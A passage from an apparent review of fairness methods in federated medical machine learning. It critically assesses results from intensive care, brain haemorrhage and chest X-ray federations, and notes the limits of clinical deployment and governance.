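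Changes to local training coincided with much larger improvements. Part of the improvement comes from better outlining, since groups can't differ much when errors are rare. The hip gap under FedAvg fell from 0.0093 to 0.0004. It would have fallen only to about 0.0024 if it had shrunk in proportion to the average error, so the new training appears to have narrowed the relative gap too.

But the widest gap in the table is only 1.4 percentage points, and the study's significance tests compare accuracy, not fairness. Some results also need checking, because two of the hip configurations have identical figures on all four measures, as do two of the knee configurations. Alam and colleagues describe the federation as simulated and call for validation at independent institutions.

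### Records from separate hospitals

#### Eleven intensive care units

The study by Cui and colleagues is the closest to a real hospital federation. It used records from 11 hospitals in eICU, an American intensive care database, with each hospital as a site. A logistic regression predicted whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than a week. The sensitive attribute was race, which the model did not use as a feature, and the fairness gap was the demographic parity difference within each hospital.

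Their method, FCFL, limits the gap at every hospital and minimises the loss at the worst-served one. The largest of 11 losses can switch abruptly from one hospital to another during training, so they replace it with a smooth approximation:

$$\delta\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{F_k/\delta}$$

The approximate maximum loss is never below the largest loss and exceeds it by at most $\delta\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of hospitals. With 11 hospitals and $\delta=0.01$, that is 0.024. While the model exceeds a limit, the server looks for a step that reduces the gaps without raising the approximate maximum loss. Once the model meets the limits, the server reduces the loss. A second stage then improves predictions at some hospitals without making them worse at others.

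The results below are averages over five random divisions into training and test data.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy at the worst hospital (%) | Largest local gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with a penalty at each hospital | 67.6 | 59.3 | 0.110 |
| FCFL, limit of 0.10 | 69.1 | 61.4 | 0.093 |
| FCFL, limit of 0.05 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 0.068 |

In a separate experiment, the largest gap was about 0.20 when the model had no fairness limit, so the penalty seems to have removed nearly half of it. This is the best evidence here that a penalty related to the pairwise one works across real hospitals. FCFL did better on average, but the penalised model's largest gap varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 0.045. FCFL's developers also tuned the baseline that it beat.

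Neither method met the stricter limit of 0.05 on test data. A single linear model may be unable to satisfy 11 local conditions at once, and sampling error inflates the largest of 11 measured gaps.

Cui and colleagues also set each hospital's limit as a share of its original gap. Tightening the limits from 100% to 20% cut the largest gap from 0.20 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy at the worst hospital from about 62% to 60%. This is a small drop, but accuracy is a coarse measure and the model was already weak.

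These experiments tested only local fairness, and Cui and colleagues note that they can't guarantee a small gap over all patients. A natural comparison would be to test a pooled penalty on the same 11 hospitals.

#### Three studies of brain haemorrhage

The three sites in Makhija and colleagues' clinical case study are separate studies of brain haemorrhage (ATACH2, MISTIE3 and ERICH), though the paper describes them as hospital locations. Each study used its own treatment protocol, so the sites differ more than a random split would. The smallest site has 560 patients, the next 1,000 and the largest 1,773. The model used 47 measurements from before treatment to predict whether the treatment would work.

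| Attribute | Method | Local accuracy (%) | Local gap | Pooled accuracy (%) | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | FedAvg | 92.9 | 0.010 | 88.9 | 0.023 |
| | FairFed | 92.5 | 0.002 | 88.5 | 0.008 |
| | EquiFL | 93.2 | 0.007 | 89.1 | 0.000 |
| Race | FedAvg | 91.3 | 0.02 | 86.2 | 0.17 |
| | FairFed | 91.9 | 0.01 | 86.7 | 0.15 |
| | EquiFL | 92.2 | 0.01 | 89.0 | 0.05 |

The gender gap was at most about two percentage points before any mitigation, so this test had little room to show a benefit. FairFed, which changes the sites' weights, had a smaller local gender gap than EquiFL, which uses a penalty.

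The pooled gap between racial groups fell much more, from 0.17 to 0.05, while accuracy rose by almost three points. But FedAvg's gap had a standard deviation of 0.1, and some of the five racial categories were small. EquiFL's pooled figures also describe the averaged model, which a new hospital might adopt, rather than the partly local versions that the three sites would use. Patients at those sites would experience the local gaps.

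Those local gaps, between 0.002 and 0.010, are surprisingly small. If the case study held out 15% of patients for testing, as the other EquiFL experiments did, the three test sets had about 84, 150 and 266 patients. A perfectly fair model that gave a positive prediction to 10% of them would show an average gender gap of about 0.04 by chance. The reported gaps may be differences in average probability, which vary less than differences in yes-or-no predictions. Or the model may have given nearly everyone at a site the same prediction, which accuracy alone can't rule out. True positive rates for each group would settle this.

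#### Two collections of chest X-rays

*FairFedMed* includes a federation of two real sources, the American collections CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with 10,000 chest X-rays from each. CheXpert has more white and younger patients, and MIMIC-CXR has more women and more Asian patients. The researchers sampled the images so that 40.5% of those from each collection showed disease. This makes methods easier to compare but removes a difference in disease rates that actual hospitals would have to deal with.

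The benchmark also has a simulated part, which divides 16,681 patients from one eye hospital among three sites. The task there is to detect glaucoma, and the sites differ only slightly in their mix of patients.

*FairFedMed* introduces FairLoRA, which adapts a large pretrained image model by adding a small correction to its weights. The correction for group $g$ is $US_gV$, where all groups share the matrices $U$ and $V$ but each has its own scaling values $S_g$. The paper reports that FairLoRA is both fairer and more accurate than existing federated methods. However, FairLoRA gains fairness by treating groups differently inside the model, whereas a pairwise penalty can train a single model that doesn't use the group as an input. These results support group-specific adaptation, which some hospitals may not be allowed to use.

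### Use in clinical care

Few federated health models have reached patients. Mir and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that five (13%) went beyond experiments. They describe these five as real-world validation in one place and clinical deployment in another, so the number of models in use may be smaller. It is also unclear from the count whether any of the five used a fairness penalty. Six studies in the review dealt with COVID-19, where hospitals had an urgent reason to cooperate, but most of those also used past records.

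The clinical experiments described here all used past or artificial records. None used a model trained with a pairwise penalty in patient care, so they can't show whether a smaller gap in predictions would lead doctors to treat patients more equally.

Responsibility is a further obstacle. Only 16 of the 38 studies discussed governance, and seven of those mentioned the need for an oversight body. When a federated model harms a patient, it is often unclear whether the hospital that uses it, the hospitals that supplied data, the developers or the server's operator is responsible. This is also unclear if a gap between patient groups reopens after training. A hospital can measure the gap among its own patients but can't retrain the shared model alone, so the federation has to agree beforehand who will monitor the gap and who can withdraw the model.
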